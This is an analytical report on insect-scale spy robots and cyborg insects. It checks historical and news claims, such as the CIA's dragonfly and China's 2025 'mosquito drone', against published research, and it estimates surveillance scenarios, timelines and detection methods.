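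Assuming that a robot can fly for one minute on a battery is optimistic, since no MIT robot has yet flown on one. Wear also increases the number of robots needed. If a robot's muscles last about 1,550 seconds, as in MIT's 750-milligram robot, keeping one robot in the air for an eight-hour day would use up about 19 robots' worth of muscles. Watching a place 14 metres away would use up about 56 robots' worth, because three robots would be in the air at any time, two of them on their way there or back.

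The 14-metre example requires 180 flights an hour, so if 1 percent of flights ended in a crash or a wrong turn, the group would lose about 14 robots in a working day. Any lost robot could reveal the operation, and the operator would have to get in to recover it. Repeated flights also give people more chances to notice the robots. If each flight had an independent 1 percent chance of being seen, there would be an 84 percent chance that someone would see a robot within the first hour.

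Building the robots also takes labor and money. Festo makes every BionicBee by hand, and each one needs a short test flight to adjust its controller because even tiny differences affect how it flies. At a few hundred dollars each, the price of a Crazyflie, 183 robots would cost tens of thousands of dollars, far more than a hidden recorder. Cyborg insects are easier to prepare in quantity. At 68 seconds each, the Singapore robot arm could equip 61 cockroaches in a little over an hour.

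Chip-making methods could reduce the cost much further. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a microscopic swimming robot, like those described earlier, below one US cent. These robots are cheap because they are flat circuits that factories can print by the thousand, whereas a flying robot needs muscles, hinges and wings that fit together in three dimensions and survive hundreds of beats a second.

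Numbers help most when only one robot has to succeed. If each robot had a 10 percent chance of reaching a room, the chance that at least one of 20 got there would be 88 percent. This assumes they fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad hinge or a collision, but a closed door or a strong draft would stop all 20. Extra robots can also search separate rooms at the same time or watch one room from several angles, but they do not make each camera sharper or each battery last longer.

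Unreliable robots can make a group perform worse. Coppola and colleagues cite research in which a larger group did less well than a smaller group of more reliable robots, or even a single one. A flying robot that loses control may also hit its neighbours and cause them to fail.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

The best-known argument about large numbers of small drones began with *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, paid for the film. It shows palm-sized autonomous drones that find and kill individual people, first in a company's sales presentation and then in mass attacks. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Crowder (2017) that the film grew out of his one-page outline.

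Paul Scharre, a former US defence official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied the next month in *IEEE Spectrum*. A summary from CNAS (2017) calls the film "very much science fiction". Scharre accepted that the technology existed but rejected four of the film's other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

- governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction
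- there are no effective defences against them
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks

He considered these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine that their central concern was scale. A larger attack with ordinary weapons needs more people, but weapons that choose their own targets do not each need an operator, so a small group could launch as many as it could obtain. They wanted a treaty to prevent mass production before such weapons became common.

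In a second reply, which CNAS (2018) summarises, Scharre said that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would respond. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, also acknowledged that several non-state groups had just launched drone attacks meant to overwhelm defences by numbers. Those attacks weaken his fourth objection, though the drones were much larger than the ones in the film. His first objection now looks weaker for drones in general, because Russia and Ukraine have built huge numbers of small attack drones, but most of those have human pilots. Defences have improved, as he expected, but they have not stopped every attack.

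The Future of Life Institute later released a sequel and, in announcing it, supported the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for legally binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Neither side was arguing about robots the size of an insect. Russell (2022) maintains that all the component technologies for autonomous weapons existed by 2015, and the smallest platform he lists is a quadcopter 3 centimetres across. Palm-sized drones belong to the nano-drone class, which has much looser limits on flight time, payload and onboard computing than insect-sized robots do. Larger drones have flown in bigger groups. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* mentions an unarmed US military demonstration with more than 100 "micro drones" in 2016.

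The argument about scale applies much less to insect-scale robots, because it depends on machines that are cheap to make in large numbers and can reach a target without a pilot. Flying robots under 3 grams are mostly handmade prototypes and have not yet reached a target without a pilot.

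## Claims and forecasts of insect-sized spy drones, checked against the record

Intelligence agencies have wanted insect-sized flying robots since at least the early 1970s, when the CIA paid for one. Most later claims rest on a forecast, a short video or a research robot mistaken for a product. One of these claims led to a real advance, but it was different from the one the headlines described.

### The CIA's dragonfly

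The CIA needed a way to deliver a listening device, according to a memoir by Charles Adkins, who ran the project. The memoir is among the records that the CIA (2019) released to a freedom of information requester. A colleague showed Adkins tiny glass beads that could work as remote microphones, because a laser beam reflected from a bead would carry a trace of the sound around it. The colleague wanted a robotic bumblebee to carry the beads, but Adkins and a contractor calculated that a bumblebee was too heavy for its wing area and too hard to keep stable. A scientist whose hobby was watchmaking then suggested a dragonfly. He tossed a dried one from his collection into the air, and it circled about twice before landing on the desk.

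The team called its machine the Insectothopter. It was 6 centimetres long and 9 across. A small amount of propellant produced gas that drove the wings up and down, and the surplus gas escaped at the rear as a jet that pushed the craft forward. It could fly by flapping alone at 0.8 grams, but it needed the jet at its full launch weight of 1 gram, and the April 1974 project report describes that version's flapping as "cosmetic". An operator steered it left or right by aiming a laser at it.

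The aim was to place a listening device on a target at least 100 metres away. Measurements indicated a range of 200 metres and a flight time of 60 seconds, but the team had steered the craft only in unpowered glides on an indoor range. The powered flights took place outdoors with the controls fixed. Keeping the laser on the craft demanded a lot of the operator, the craft had no pitch control, and the microphone was still too big and heavy to fly.

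According to the CIA's museum page, the Insectothopter never became operational because crosswinds above 5 miles an hour (2.2 metres a second) pushed it off course. The craft's low speed supports this explanation. It cruised at only about 4.6 metres a second, so a crosswind of 2.2 metres a second would carry it almost half a metre sideways for every metre forward unless somebody corrected its path. The 1974 report mentions flights in winds of up to 10 miles an hour with heading errors of less than about 6 degrees, but a craft can hold its heading while the wind carries it sideways.

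The project had other problems besides wind. According to the 1974 report, potential users were losing interest, finishing the work would cost more than expected, and nobody had found a mission for the device. The CIA had spent about $145,000 by then. The museum page also says that the agency used the laser link to intercept sound, which makes the Insectothopter seem like a working listening device, but the project never reached that stage.

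The Insectothopter carried its own energy, which most insect-scale flyers still cannot do half a century later. But flight was easier for it than for them because it flew forward like a glider and did not have to hover. This also meant it could not stop to look or listen until it landed.

### Forecasts, programmes and real flies

In the late 2000s the US Air Force Research Laboratory set target dates of 2015 for a bird-sized drone and 2030 for an insect-sized one. The first target was realistic, since the company AeroVironment flew a DARPA-funded, 19-gram robotic hummingbird with a camera in 2011. The 2030 target can't be checked yet.

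In 2018, DARPA started SHRIMP (Short-Range Independent Microrobotic Platforms), a programme for much smaller robots. The robots had to be lighter than a gram, smaller than a cubic centimetre and able to work without a wire. The programme's stated purpose was to help after disasters. DARPA wanted better actuators and power sources, which suggests that it saw these as the main obstacles. It planned to compare the robots in contests such as jumping, weightlifting and climbing. The programme does not appear to have publicly produced an insect-like flyer. DARPA spokesperson Tabatha Thompson says in the fact check *Video shows an actual fly, not a US military drone* that the agency has created mechanical drones for the military, but none that are insect-like. Her statement does not cover the rest of the US government.

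Nguyen (2022), in *Facebook video shows an actual fly, not a 'polymer drone'*, traced a claim about the US military's "polymer drone flies" to footage of a person handling a live fly. Truth or Fiction found that diagrams of "fly nano drones" supposedly used by French troops were fake, and that photographs of alleged insect spy drones showed Harvard's RoboBee.

Fact checkers have sometimes understated what has been built. Logically Facts was right that the "polymer fly" was a real fly, but added that nobody had yet built a flapping-wing device. The RoboBee had made controlled flights nine years before the video that Nguyen checked. The same article mentions a private company's agreement to deliver a working prototype to the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2022. The agreement shows that the Air Force was interested, but not that the prototype flew.

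### Ten seconds of television in June 2025

The mosquito-like robot from China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) became famous from very little footage. State television showed it for about ten seconds, according to MrOrz, a contributor to the Taiwanese fact-checking project Cofacts. A student, Liang Hexiang, held up a robot with a stick-shaped body and two leaf-like wings and recommended it for reconnaissance and special missions. The programme demonstrated no other abilities.

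The Asia Business Daily's *You Wouldn't Even Notice If It Followed You* traces the robot's measurements to two Chinese web outlets, Zhonghua Net and Kuaikeji, which cited an announcement by the university. Zhonghua Net called it the first autonomous mosquito-sized flying robot and reported that it was 2 centimetres long, with a 3-centimetre wingspan, and weighed less than 0.3 grams. A real mosquito weighs about 2.5 milligrams, so a robot close to that weight limit would be over a hundred times as heavy.

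Within days, press coverage had added sensors to the robot's description. PetaPixel's *China's Mosquito Drone Has Tiny Cameras for Spying* (2025) lists cameras and microphones as features. Min cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo for a rate of 500 wingbeats a second. A month later, *Insect-Sized Microdrones* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025), which the US National Defense University republished, repeated all of these claims as fact and based a warning about biological threats on them. The OECD's database classed the robot as an AI hazard partly because of its "autonomous insect-like flight capabilities", which nobody had demonstrated.

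Some reports added stranger claims. *当机器人拥有『生物超能力』* (2025), an article in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报, describes the robot flying through rainstorms and disposing of bombs. A raindrop 3 millimetres wide weighs about 14 milligrams and falls at roughly 8 metres a second. If one hit a 0.3-gram robot squarely and stuck, it would knock the robot downwards at more than 30 centimetres a second. MrOrz examined a Chinese social media video that credited the robot with disabling enemy electronics, and found that only about seven seconds came from the broadcast. Other parts were taken from a virtual-reality film and National Geographic footage of the RoboBee.

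The story resurfaced in June 2026, when the Russian military television channel Звезда reported the robot as a new development in *В Китае ученые разработали микродрон размером с комара*. Its source was another news site, which had taken the story from a Telegram channel. A month later, *這不是蚊子 是間諜! 中國微型仿生無人機可50架編隊「分散式偵察矩陣」但* (李, 2026) added the claim that 50 of the drones could fly in formation. Both reports included some reservations, and the Russian one said that the developers had not solved the problem of short battery life.

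Outside experts were more careful, but most of them had only the same ten seconds to judge from. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the Telegraph that such drones could follow people or listen to conversations indoors. CSET's *China unveils mosquito-sized drone* (2025) confirms that he commented. In the version the Houston Herald carried, Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation worries about small drones entering secure government buildings. The article also notes that many such buildings block wireless signals, so a drone that got in might be unable to send anything out.

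Others doubted that it would be much use. An analyst cited by ThePrint said the robot would have little effect in wartime because of its limited capacity, short range and probably short battery life. The EurAsian Times' *Striking Display Of Tech! China Flaunts “Super Stealthy” Drone* notes that China had not disclosed the battery life, range or payload, and that state television may exaggerate. It nevertheless says that the drone can operate in swarms.

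### The robot in the university's 2025 paper

Six weeks after the broadcast, NUDT researchers published measurements of a real flying robot in *An Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Micro Aerial Vehicle Inspired by Tumblers* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The robot weighs 241 milligrams, close to the weight in the news reports, but its wingspan is 68 millimetres, more than twice the reported figure, so it is probably not the one that Liang held up. The paper is still much better evidence than the broadcast of what the university could do in mid-2025.

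The robot rights itself like a tumbler toy, using a light, hollow cylinder of plastic film above its body. When the robot tips or slides sideways, air pushes on the cylinder and turns the robot upright again. It uses no sensors or feedback, and both piezoelectric actuators receive a fixed signal. The robot stayed in the air for more than 15 seconds, within 10 centimetres of its starting point in each horizontal direction. Without the cylinder, it rolled over as soon as it reached its highest point.

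In their abstract, Lu and colleagues call this flight "untethered", which normally means that a robot carries its own power. This one did not, and a laboratory controller supplied its drive signal through cables, whose weight affected how high it hovered. In one test the researchers stirred the cables with a plastic pipe to make the robot somersault, and it fell about 37 centimetres before it recovered. They list a battery and an onboard high-voltage circuit as future work. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily conclude that the Chinese robot already flew on onboard power.

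The gusts were also weaker than a light breeze. A fan blowing at up to 2.6 kilometres an hour (0.7 metres a second) tilted the robot by as much as 75 degrees, though the robot steadied itself within a second.

The table compares the main claims with this robot.

| Claim about the mosquito-like robot | Where it appears | NUDT's published robot, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm wingspan, under 0.3 g | The Asia Business Daily, from Chinese web outlets | 6.8 cm, 0.241 g |
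| Autonomous flight | the same outlets | no onboard power, sensors or steering |
| 500 wingbeats a second | Min, Giordano and DiEuliis | 80 to 89 |
| Cameras and microphones | PetaPixel, Giordano and DiEuliis | none reported |
| Flight in heavy rain | 海峡都市报 | recovered from fan gusts of 0.7 m/s |
| Formations of 50 | 李 | flew alone |

The press paid too little attention to the actuators' durability. Lu and colleagues report that the actuators ran for over 24 hours with little loss of performance, which at 80 beats a second is almost 7 million cycles. They also report that the robot can stay in the air for more than 40 minutes without damage, whereas MIT had to replace its robot's soft muscles after about 26 minutes of flight. Wear is therefore a much smaller problem for this type of robot, as long as it has a continuous supply of power.

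*An insect-scale flapping-wing micro aerial vehicle inspired by tumblers*, the EurekAlert! news release for the paper, lists reconnaissance and search and rescue as future uses.

### Four minutes on a battery

In October 2026 the same group solved much of the power problem. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 984-milligram robot that flew for more than 240 seconds on its own battery. Earlier battery-powered flights by comparable robots had lasted less than a second.

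Three changes made this possible. The robot's four piezoelectric actuators, arranged in a cross, can lift up to 1,850 milligrams and vibrate against each other like the prongs of a tuning fork, so less energy goes into shaking the body. The 173-milligram circuit that raises the battery's 3.7 volts to 210 is about 45 percent efficient, compared with 28 percent for the RoboBee X-Wing's converter. And the robot is big enough to lift a 350-milligram battery, so it doesn't need the very small cells that had held back lighter designs.

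The battery stores about 133 joules, or 380 joules per gram. At takeoff the robot uses 400 milliwatts, which is only 1.1 watts per gram of battery, an ordinary rate for a small lithium cell. In a bench test at the required current, the battery lasted 280 seconds and delivered about 84 percent of its energy. When the robot actively controlled its height, its average consumption rose to 634 milliwatts and its estimated endurance fell to about 125 seconds. At that rate the battery delivers only about 60 percent of its energy before it can no longer keep the robot flying.

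The four-minute flight was also easier than free hovering. The robot rose until the ceiling stopped it and stayed there, where wings can produce extra lift. The best evidence of controlled flight is a hover of more than a minute at a height of 50 centimetres. In another test, the robot climbed more than 10 metres.

This robot cannot yet fly to a chosen place. All four actuators share one drive signal, so an operator can make it rise or sink by Bluetooth but cannot tilt it towards a target. It also turns slowly around its vertical axis, which would turn a camera away from its subject. Lu and colleagues report no camera or microphone. They show an outdoor takeoff, but the damping cylinder that keeps the robot upright also catches the wind.

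The Chinese robot could probably lift a camera. At takeoff voltage, its wings produce 266 milligrams more lift than the robot weighs, three times the mass of the beetle camera and its radio. The sensing and computing package from the MIT robot, which Zewe announced four weeks later, weighs 244 milligrams. With that package, the Chinese robot would have a maximum lift of about 1.5 times its weight, above the 1.3 that the MIT group recommends for accurate flight. The two robots have complementary strengths, since the Chinese one carries its power source and the MIT one can sense its motion and steer.

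Combining them would require separate signals for the robot's actuators, and therefore a heavier circuit, as well as a way to turn small differences between its wings into reliable steering. MIT's electronics would add up to 120 milliwatts. The flight might then last between one and a half and three minutes, judging by the battery's behaviour at the two measured power levels. The published figures don't rule out such a flight.

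The 2026 paper also casts doubt on the older headlines. According to its introduction, no flapping robot weighing less than a gram had previously achieved sustained, stable, untethered flight. If that is true, the robot shown on television in June 2025 had not done so either.

### The Black Hornet

Armies already use a very small spy drone, the Black Hornet, which is a helicopter with a main rotor, a tail rotor and a body that looks like a toy aircraft. It began as a Norwegian product and now belongs to the American company Teledyne FLIR. British troops used an early version in Afghanistan, and forces in more than 40 countries have since bought it, including those of the United States and France. Truth or Fiction puts the 2019 French contract at $89 million.

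Published sizes for the Black Hornet differ because there have been several versions. Truth or Fiction gives a weight of 18 grams with the battery and a length of 16 centimetres, which fits an early model. The DARPA fact check gives about an ounce, or 28 grams. Teledyne FLIR lists the current Black Hornet 4 at 70 grams, with more than 30 minutes of flight, a 12-megapixel daytime camera and a thermal camera. DroneXL (2025) compares the Black Hornet with the mosquito-like robot, although the robot had no published flight time.

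The Black Hornet has become about four times as heavy since it entered service. As batteries and cameras improved, its makers gave soldiers longer flights, sharper pictures and more resistance to wind rather than making the drone smaller. Buyers who need to see over a wall or into the next street apparently value those improvements more than a drone that looks like an insect.

| Machine | Mass (g) | Energy in flight | Flight time | What the operator controls | Recording |
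|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insectothopter, 1974 | 1.0 | propellant on board | 60 s | left and right, in glides only | microphone too heavy to fly |
| NUDT robot, 2025 | 0.24 | wire | over 15 s | height | none reported |
| NUDT robot, 2026 | 0.98 | battery | over 240 s | height | none reported |
| MIT robot, 2026 | 1.29 | wire | 10 s with onboard computing, 30 s with an outside computer | height and direction | none suited to surveillance |
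| Black Hornet 4 | 70 | battery | over 30 min | full flight path | daylight and thermal cameras |

### Could secret programmes be ahead?

All of this evidence is public, but governments do not publish everything they build. The CIA, for example, did not release Adkins's 1974 report on the Insectothopter for 45 years. Arlington Magazine's *Dragonfly Spies* reports that the collector Keith Melton owns what he describes as a KGB replica of a dragonfly drone, acquired in Moscow. If he is right, Soviet intelligence knew about the design, but the replica does not show that the KGB's version flew.

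A secret programme could have built a robot that combines abilities university groups have shown separately, and it could have engineered the robot better. By the helicopter formula, a 984-milligram robot with a 6.8-centimetre wingspan needs at least 10 milliwatts to hover, and NUDT's uses 400. No real wing will reach that minimum, but the gap leaves plenty of room for improvement. If a secret programme had doubled both the robot's efficiency and the energy in its battery, the robot could fly for sixteen minutes instead of four.

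A large secret lead in batteries is less likely. Phone and car makers spend far more on them than an intelligence agency could justify for a tiny drone, and a better cell would sell for a large profit on the open market. NUDT, a military university, also published the weight, voltage and efficiency of its most advanced battery-powered flyer, which is weak evidence that it is not hiding something much better. It may have withheld a later model, but probably not one so much better that it made this paper pointless.

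A secret robot would face some of the same limits as a published one, including lens blur, the loss of radio signal in walls and the push of wind on a light body. Making the robot smaller would not extend its flight. A 0.3-gram copy of NUDT's robot, with the same proportions and efficiency, would still fly for about four minutes at most.

An agency would also need a reason to use such a robot. The Insectothopter lost support partly because nobody could name a mission for it, even though listening devices then had to be physically brought into a room. Many targets now carry a phone with a camera, a microphone and a permanent network connection. An insect-sized drone would have to do something that a compromised phone or a hidden recorder could not, and do it well enough to justify the risk of leaving unusual evidence behind.

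## Which surveillance and misuse scenarios are plausible, and when

A surveillance task has five steps: reaching the target, staying there, recording, getting the data out and avoiding notice. For each of six scenarios, the table shows the first step that the best insect-scale machines of December 2026 cannot complete.

| Scenario | First step that fails | What does the job better today | Judgement (inference) |
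|---|---|---|---|
| Short indoor look by a flying robot | reaching the room | nano-drone | within about five years |
| Perched or crawling listening device | reaching the room | compromised phone, hidden recorder | crawler possible now on smooth floors; flyer within about five years |
| Cyborg insect sent into a building | staying in a chosen place | nano-drone, small ground robot | short search possible now; holding a position in five to fifteen years |
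| Following a person outdoors | keeping up | phone location data, larger drone | a few minutes in calm air in five to fifteen years |
| Continuous coverage of a district | staying in the air | fixed cameras, phone data | no known route |
| Coordinated swarm of gram-scale flyers | reaching the target together | a few nano-drones | five to fifteen years |

"Possible now" means an existing machine could probably do the job at least once in favourable conditions. The later dates are for a first public demonstration in an ordinary building or street, without a power wire or motion capture, though a human pilot may help. Routine use would take longer.

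### A short look indoors

In one scenario, a robot flies in through an open door, hovers for a minute and sends out a few pictures. The 3-gram DelFly Micro flew with a camera for about three minutes, so a skilled pilot could probably already get a crude glimpse of a room with one. A steadily hovering robot of 1 to 1.5 grams can't do this yet, because no one has combined the onboard battery of NUDT's 2026 flyer with the steering of MIT's robot.

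Even with a camera, the Chinese robot would stay just within its weight limit. It would weigh 1,312 milligrams with the MIT electronics, the beetle camera and the camera's radio. At the recommended lift-to-weight ratio of 1.3, that leaves 111 milligrams for the extra circuitry needed to steer. Building the robot would take careful engineering but no new battery chemistry or new kind of actuator, so five years seems enough.

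This scenario would become "possible now" if an insect-scale robot flew on battery power from one room into another and returned a recognisable picture. If nobody has combined steering and a battery in one robot by about 2029, the five-year estimate will look too optimistic. The first pictures would probably show how many people were in the room but not who they were. A nano-drone already flies longer and carries a better camera, but people are more likely to notice it.

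### A listening device that perches or crawls

BHMbot, a crawling robot, has carried a microphone to a hidden loudspeaker and back, and after a short run its battery could still power a microphone for most of a day. A crawling listening device is therefore possible now on a smooth floor with an operator nearby. In most buildings, a door sill, thick carpet or staircase would stop it.

Landing a flyer and leaving it in place is easier than having it look around and fly back. It flies only one way, can carry a microphone much lighter than the beetle camera, and is silent once its wings stop. But no insect-scale robot with artificial muscles has yet landed at a chosen spot using its own battery. That should become possible soon after the first short flight to look around, so the same five-year estimate applies. Landing on a shelf in an unfamiliar room would demonstrate this ability. The equivalent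 test for crawlers is crossing a carpeted office with the operator out of sight.

Existing surveillance tools work better than insect-scale robots against most targets. A hidden recorder can run longer because its battery can weigh more than the whole robot. A compromised phone is even better, because its owner carries it into the room and charges it every night. The robot has an advantage only when the target's phone is secure or absent and nobody working for the operator can enter the room to plant a recorder. Few targets meet both conditions, but they probably include some of those that matter most to intelligence agencies.

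### A cyborg insect sent into a building

Singapore's rescue team has sent cockroaches into rubble, and German soldiers have tried them in a building. A short search with an operator nearby is therefore possible now, though neither group has published a success rate. The insects do not stay in place, because they prefer dark crevices and respond less to each successive command.

In 2018, Sawyer Fuller, an engineer at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM that he was still waiting to see repeatable flight control in living insects. He and his colleagues expected future insect-sized flyers to be electromechanical. That still looks right for flight, since the 2025 bee controller drew its power through a wire. On the ground, living insects have reached disaster sites and army trials, while most crawling robots remain in laboratories.

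Operators will probably be able to hold an insect at a chosen viewpoint in five to fifteen years. This would require a way to locate the insect without outside cameras and a form of stimulation that keeps working. A trial in an unfamiliar building could shorten this estimate if it reported every failure and success. A nano-drone or small ground robot gives soldiers a steadier picture wherever it fits, so they would have reason to use a cockroach only in gaps too narrow for those machines.

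### Following a person outdoors

People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, twice the MIT robot's top speed with onboard sensors. To follow someone into a breeze of 2 metres a second, a robot would need an airspeed of 3.4 metres a second. The NUDT robot would run out of energy after an estimated 125 seconds with active height control, in which time a person walks about 175 metres.

Bumblebees fly outdoors in much stronger wind, so aerodynamics does not rule this out. Energy storage is the larger obstacle. A 100-milligram honeybee that burns 10 milligrams of sugar an hour uses about 0.46 watts per gram of body mass. The NUDT robot uses 0.41 watts per gram at takeoff and 0.64 when it controls its height, so its power use per gram is in the same range as the bee's. But sugar holds about 44 times as much energy per gram as the robot's battery.

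The robot would need about 6 grams of battery, six times its own weight, to follow someone for an hour at the power it now uses. A more efficient robot would need less. Insect muscle loses most of its fuel's energy as heat, so an artificial muscle could in principle be more efficient.

An insect-scale robot may be able to follow someone for a few minutes in calm air within five to fifteen years. A ten-minute outdoor flight on battery power in a light breeze would justify an earlier estimate. There is no known way for such a robot to follow someone all day without recharging. Larger consumer drones can already follow a person automatically, and a stalker can do more harm with a phone's location data or a hidden tracker than with any insect-scale robot.

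### Continuous coverage of a district

Keeping one robot in the air over every 10-by-10-metre square of a 1-square-kilometre district would require 10,000 robots flying at any time. With four-minute flights, an hour's recharging and a charger directly below each post, an operator would need 160,000 robots in total.

The robots would make 150,000 flights an hour. If 1 percent of those flights ended in a crash, 1,500 robots would fall on the district every hour. A battery that lasted 500 charges would wear out in about three weeks. Even if each flight lasted ten times as long, the fleet would still need 25,000 robots. Rain or moderate wind could ground them all.

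The robots could perch to save energy, but they would then be small fixed cameras with poor lenses. Ordinary street cameras have mains power and better optics, and phone data can already show where many people go. There is no known way to provide continuous coverage with insect-scale flyers. It would require a light power source that lasts for hours and a cheap way to build, recover and repair robots by the thousand.

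### A coordinated swarm of gram-scale flyers

Coordination between these robots is still at the planning stage. Robohub's *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* reports that the MIT group wants to study how onboard sensors could help its robots avoid one another or navigate together. Each robot would first need everything the short-look scenario requires, plus a way to locate its neighbours.

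Nano-drones give a rough idea of how long capabilities take to reach gram-scale robots. An 18-gram quadcopter had onboard sensing and computing in 2021, and a robot of about a gram followed in 2026. The delay is evidently longer for coordination than for stable flight. A small group of Crazyflie drones explored an office in 2019, and more than seven years later no group of gram-scale flyers has done anything similar.

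Five to fifteen years is a reasonable estimate for when a handful of insect-scale robots could search an unfamiliar building together. A demonstration of several untethered robots under 3 grams locating each other without outside cameras would justify a date near the lower end. Launching several robots without coordination between them is easier and could happen as soon as one robot can do the job alone. For most searches today, a few nano-drones would be more useful.

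### What researchers expect

Hsiao and colleagues expect continued progress to bring "fully autonomous IMAV [insect-scale micro aerial vehicle] flights in the near future". They estimate that the battery and power electronics their MIT robot lacks would weigh 1 to 1.5 grams, and that carrying them would take a robot 15 to 35 percent larger. The equivalent parts in NUDT's robot weigh only 0.52 grams because its piezoelectric muscles need much less power. Adding sensors to a robot like NUDT's may therefore be quicker than adding a battery to MIT's.

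In January 2025, MIT's *This fast and agile robotic insect could someday aid in mechanical pollination* quoted Kevin Chen as saying that sensors, batteries and computing would be a central focus for "the next three to five years". His group delivered the sensors and computing in less than two years. It has not yet delivered the battery or achieved another goal from the same announcement, a flight of more than 10,000 seconds. That is ten times the group's record and more than six times as long as its robot's muscles lasted before they were replaced.

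Other forecasts have been less reliable. In AFCEA's *Researchers Advance Flight for Insect-Sized Robots*, University of Washington researchers expected to test their onboard sensing on RoboFly within one or two years, but MIT's robot flew with such sensors first. Researchers know the remaining problems best, but they also need funding, so their dates are better read as plans than as predictions.

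Demand from peaceful users could help pay for developing insect-scale robots. Chen told Zewe that small robots could suit "pollination or industrial surveillance", for which larger robots are too big. A robot that inspects machinery needs many of the same parts as one that spies on people.

### Engineering gaps and physical limits

Some of today's obstacles are engineering problems. Raising the efficiency of NUDT's voltage circuit from 45 percent to 75 percent, near the theoretical peak, would cut the power drawn from the battery by about 40 percent. Better design can also reduce problems with steering, landing, wear and indoor navigation.

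Battery chemistry is a firmer limit. Lithium-ion cells improve slowly, and doubling their stored energy would extend a four-minute flight to roughly eight minutes. A fuel-powered robot could avoid this limit, but it would need a light engine or fuel cell that delivers enough power for flight.

Optics limits the distance from which a robot can identify people. To recognise faces reliably, a camera needs a lens 3.4 millimetres wide at 5 metres and 34 millimetres wide at 50 metres. The larger lens is nearly as wide as a whole MIT robot. Software can fill in plausible detail but cannot recover what the lens never captured. A very small robot therefore has to come close to identify a stranger, which makes it easier to notice.

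Aerodynamic limits allow much more efficient flight, but a hovering robot will always need power to stay up and will always make some noise.

### How far AI could shorten the dates

AI has already improved the control of insect-scale robots, and this kind of improvement requires no new materials. With a learned controller, MIT's 750-milligram robot flew 447 percent faster and accelerated 255 percent more, according to Electronics360.

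Hardware results from 2026 also suggest that good design can matter more than new materials. The robot that survived a fly swatter has unusual polymer muscles but still needs a wire, while NUDT got a robot to run for four minutes on a battery by improving how familiar parts worked together. AI can search many such combinations of wing, muscle and circuit in simulation.

Someone still has to build and test the results. If building and testing take a fraction *b* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the project takes

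*T* = *T*₀ × (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

where *T*₀ is the time without AI. Take a five-year project in which AI makes the other work ten times faster. If building and testing take 40 percent of the time, the project shrinks to 2.3 years. If they take 80 percent, it still needs 4.1 years. Combining a battery with steering is probably closer to the first case, and a new battery chemistry to the second, because cells need repeated charging before anyone knows how long they last.

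AI could plausibly shorten the five-year scenarios to two or three years and move some of the later ones towards the early end of their range. Automated laboratories could shorten the times further by speeding up testing. District coverage would still require a different power source. AI can also help people find flaws in phone software, so phone hacking, the main alternative to the robots, may improve too.

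### Detecting a very small robot

*Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) lists four kinds of sensor for finding drones: cameras, radio receivers, radar and microphones. Engineers designed most existing detection systems for much larger aircraft.

**Sight.** The NUDT robot has a wingspan of 6.8 centimetres, so from 5 metres away it looks about one and a half times as wide as the full moon. People indoors would easily see it if they looked, though they might take it for an insect. A perched robot is harder to spot because it does not move.

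**Sound.** The pressure of the sound from a fluctuating force is roughly

*p* = *fF*/(2*cr*)

directly above or below the source. Here *f* is the frequency, *F* the size of the fluctuation, *c* the speed of sound and *r* the distance. If the force on the air rises and falls by the MIT robot's own weight 330 times a second, the hum is about 47 decibels at 1 metre and 33 at 5 metres. The estimate leaves out higher tones and turbulence, so the real robot may be louder. People would probably hear it across a silent room but could miss it in a busy office.

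For comparison, *TRIDENT* (2025) reports noise levels of 72 and 74 decibels for two 249-gram consumer drones. *EchoHawk* (2026) notes that microphones are cheap and emit no signal, which makes them hard to detect or jam. But wind and background noise shorten their detection range, which would be shorter still for a quiet insect-scale robot.

According to *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025), even drones under 250 grams may escape radar because they reflect so little. A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's reflecting area. If an insect-scale robot has a reflecting area of 1 square centimetre and a small quadcopter has one of 100, a radar that detects the quadcopter at 3 kilometres would detect the robot at about 950 metres.

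A flapping-wing robot may be harder to recognise than to detect. Entomologists already use special radars to follow single insects hundreds of metres up. *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) explains that radar operators can tell birds from drones by the different echoes of flapping wings and rotating blades. That test would class a flapping robot as a bird. The robot's unusually steady wingbeat might distinguish it from an animal, but only if its echo were strong enough for the radar to measure the wingbeat.

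Even a tiny robot can be found by its radio signal if it streams pictures. The signal may be hard to pick out in an office with dozens of Bluetooth devices, but it would stand out in a secure room where phones are banned. A robot that stores its recordings instead may transmit nothing, and *EchoHawk* notes that radio detection fails against autonomous drones that transmit little.

New detection systems may not close this gap. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes mobile networks to counter growing security threats from drones* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants proposals for detecting drones with mobile-phone networks, including drones that don't use those networks. At 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is 8.6 centimetres, and objects much smaller than the wavelength reflect radio waves very weakly. Such a network would probably detect quadcopters long before it detected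 insect-scale robots.

An ordinary window screen stops any flying robot large enough to carry a camera, and a well-sealed door stops most crawling ones. Leaving phones outside a confidential meeting protects against eavesdropping through them, which is a much more common threat.

### Drone rules and their weight thresholds

In the United States, drones weighing 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less are exempt from registration only if people fly them for recreation, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *How to Register Your Drone*. Under Part 107, the general rules for small drones, owners must register a drone "regardless of weight".

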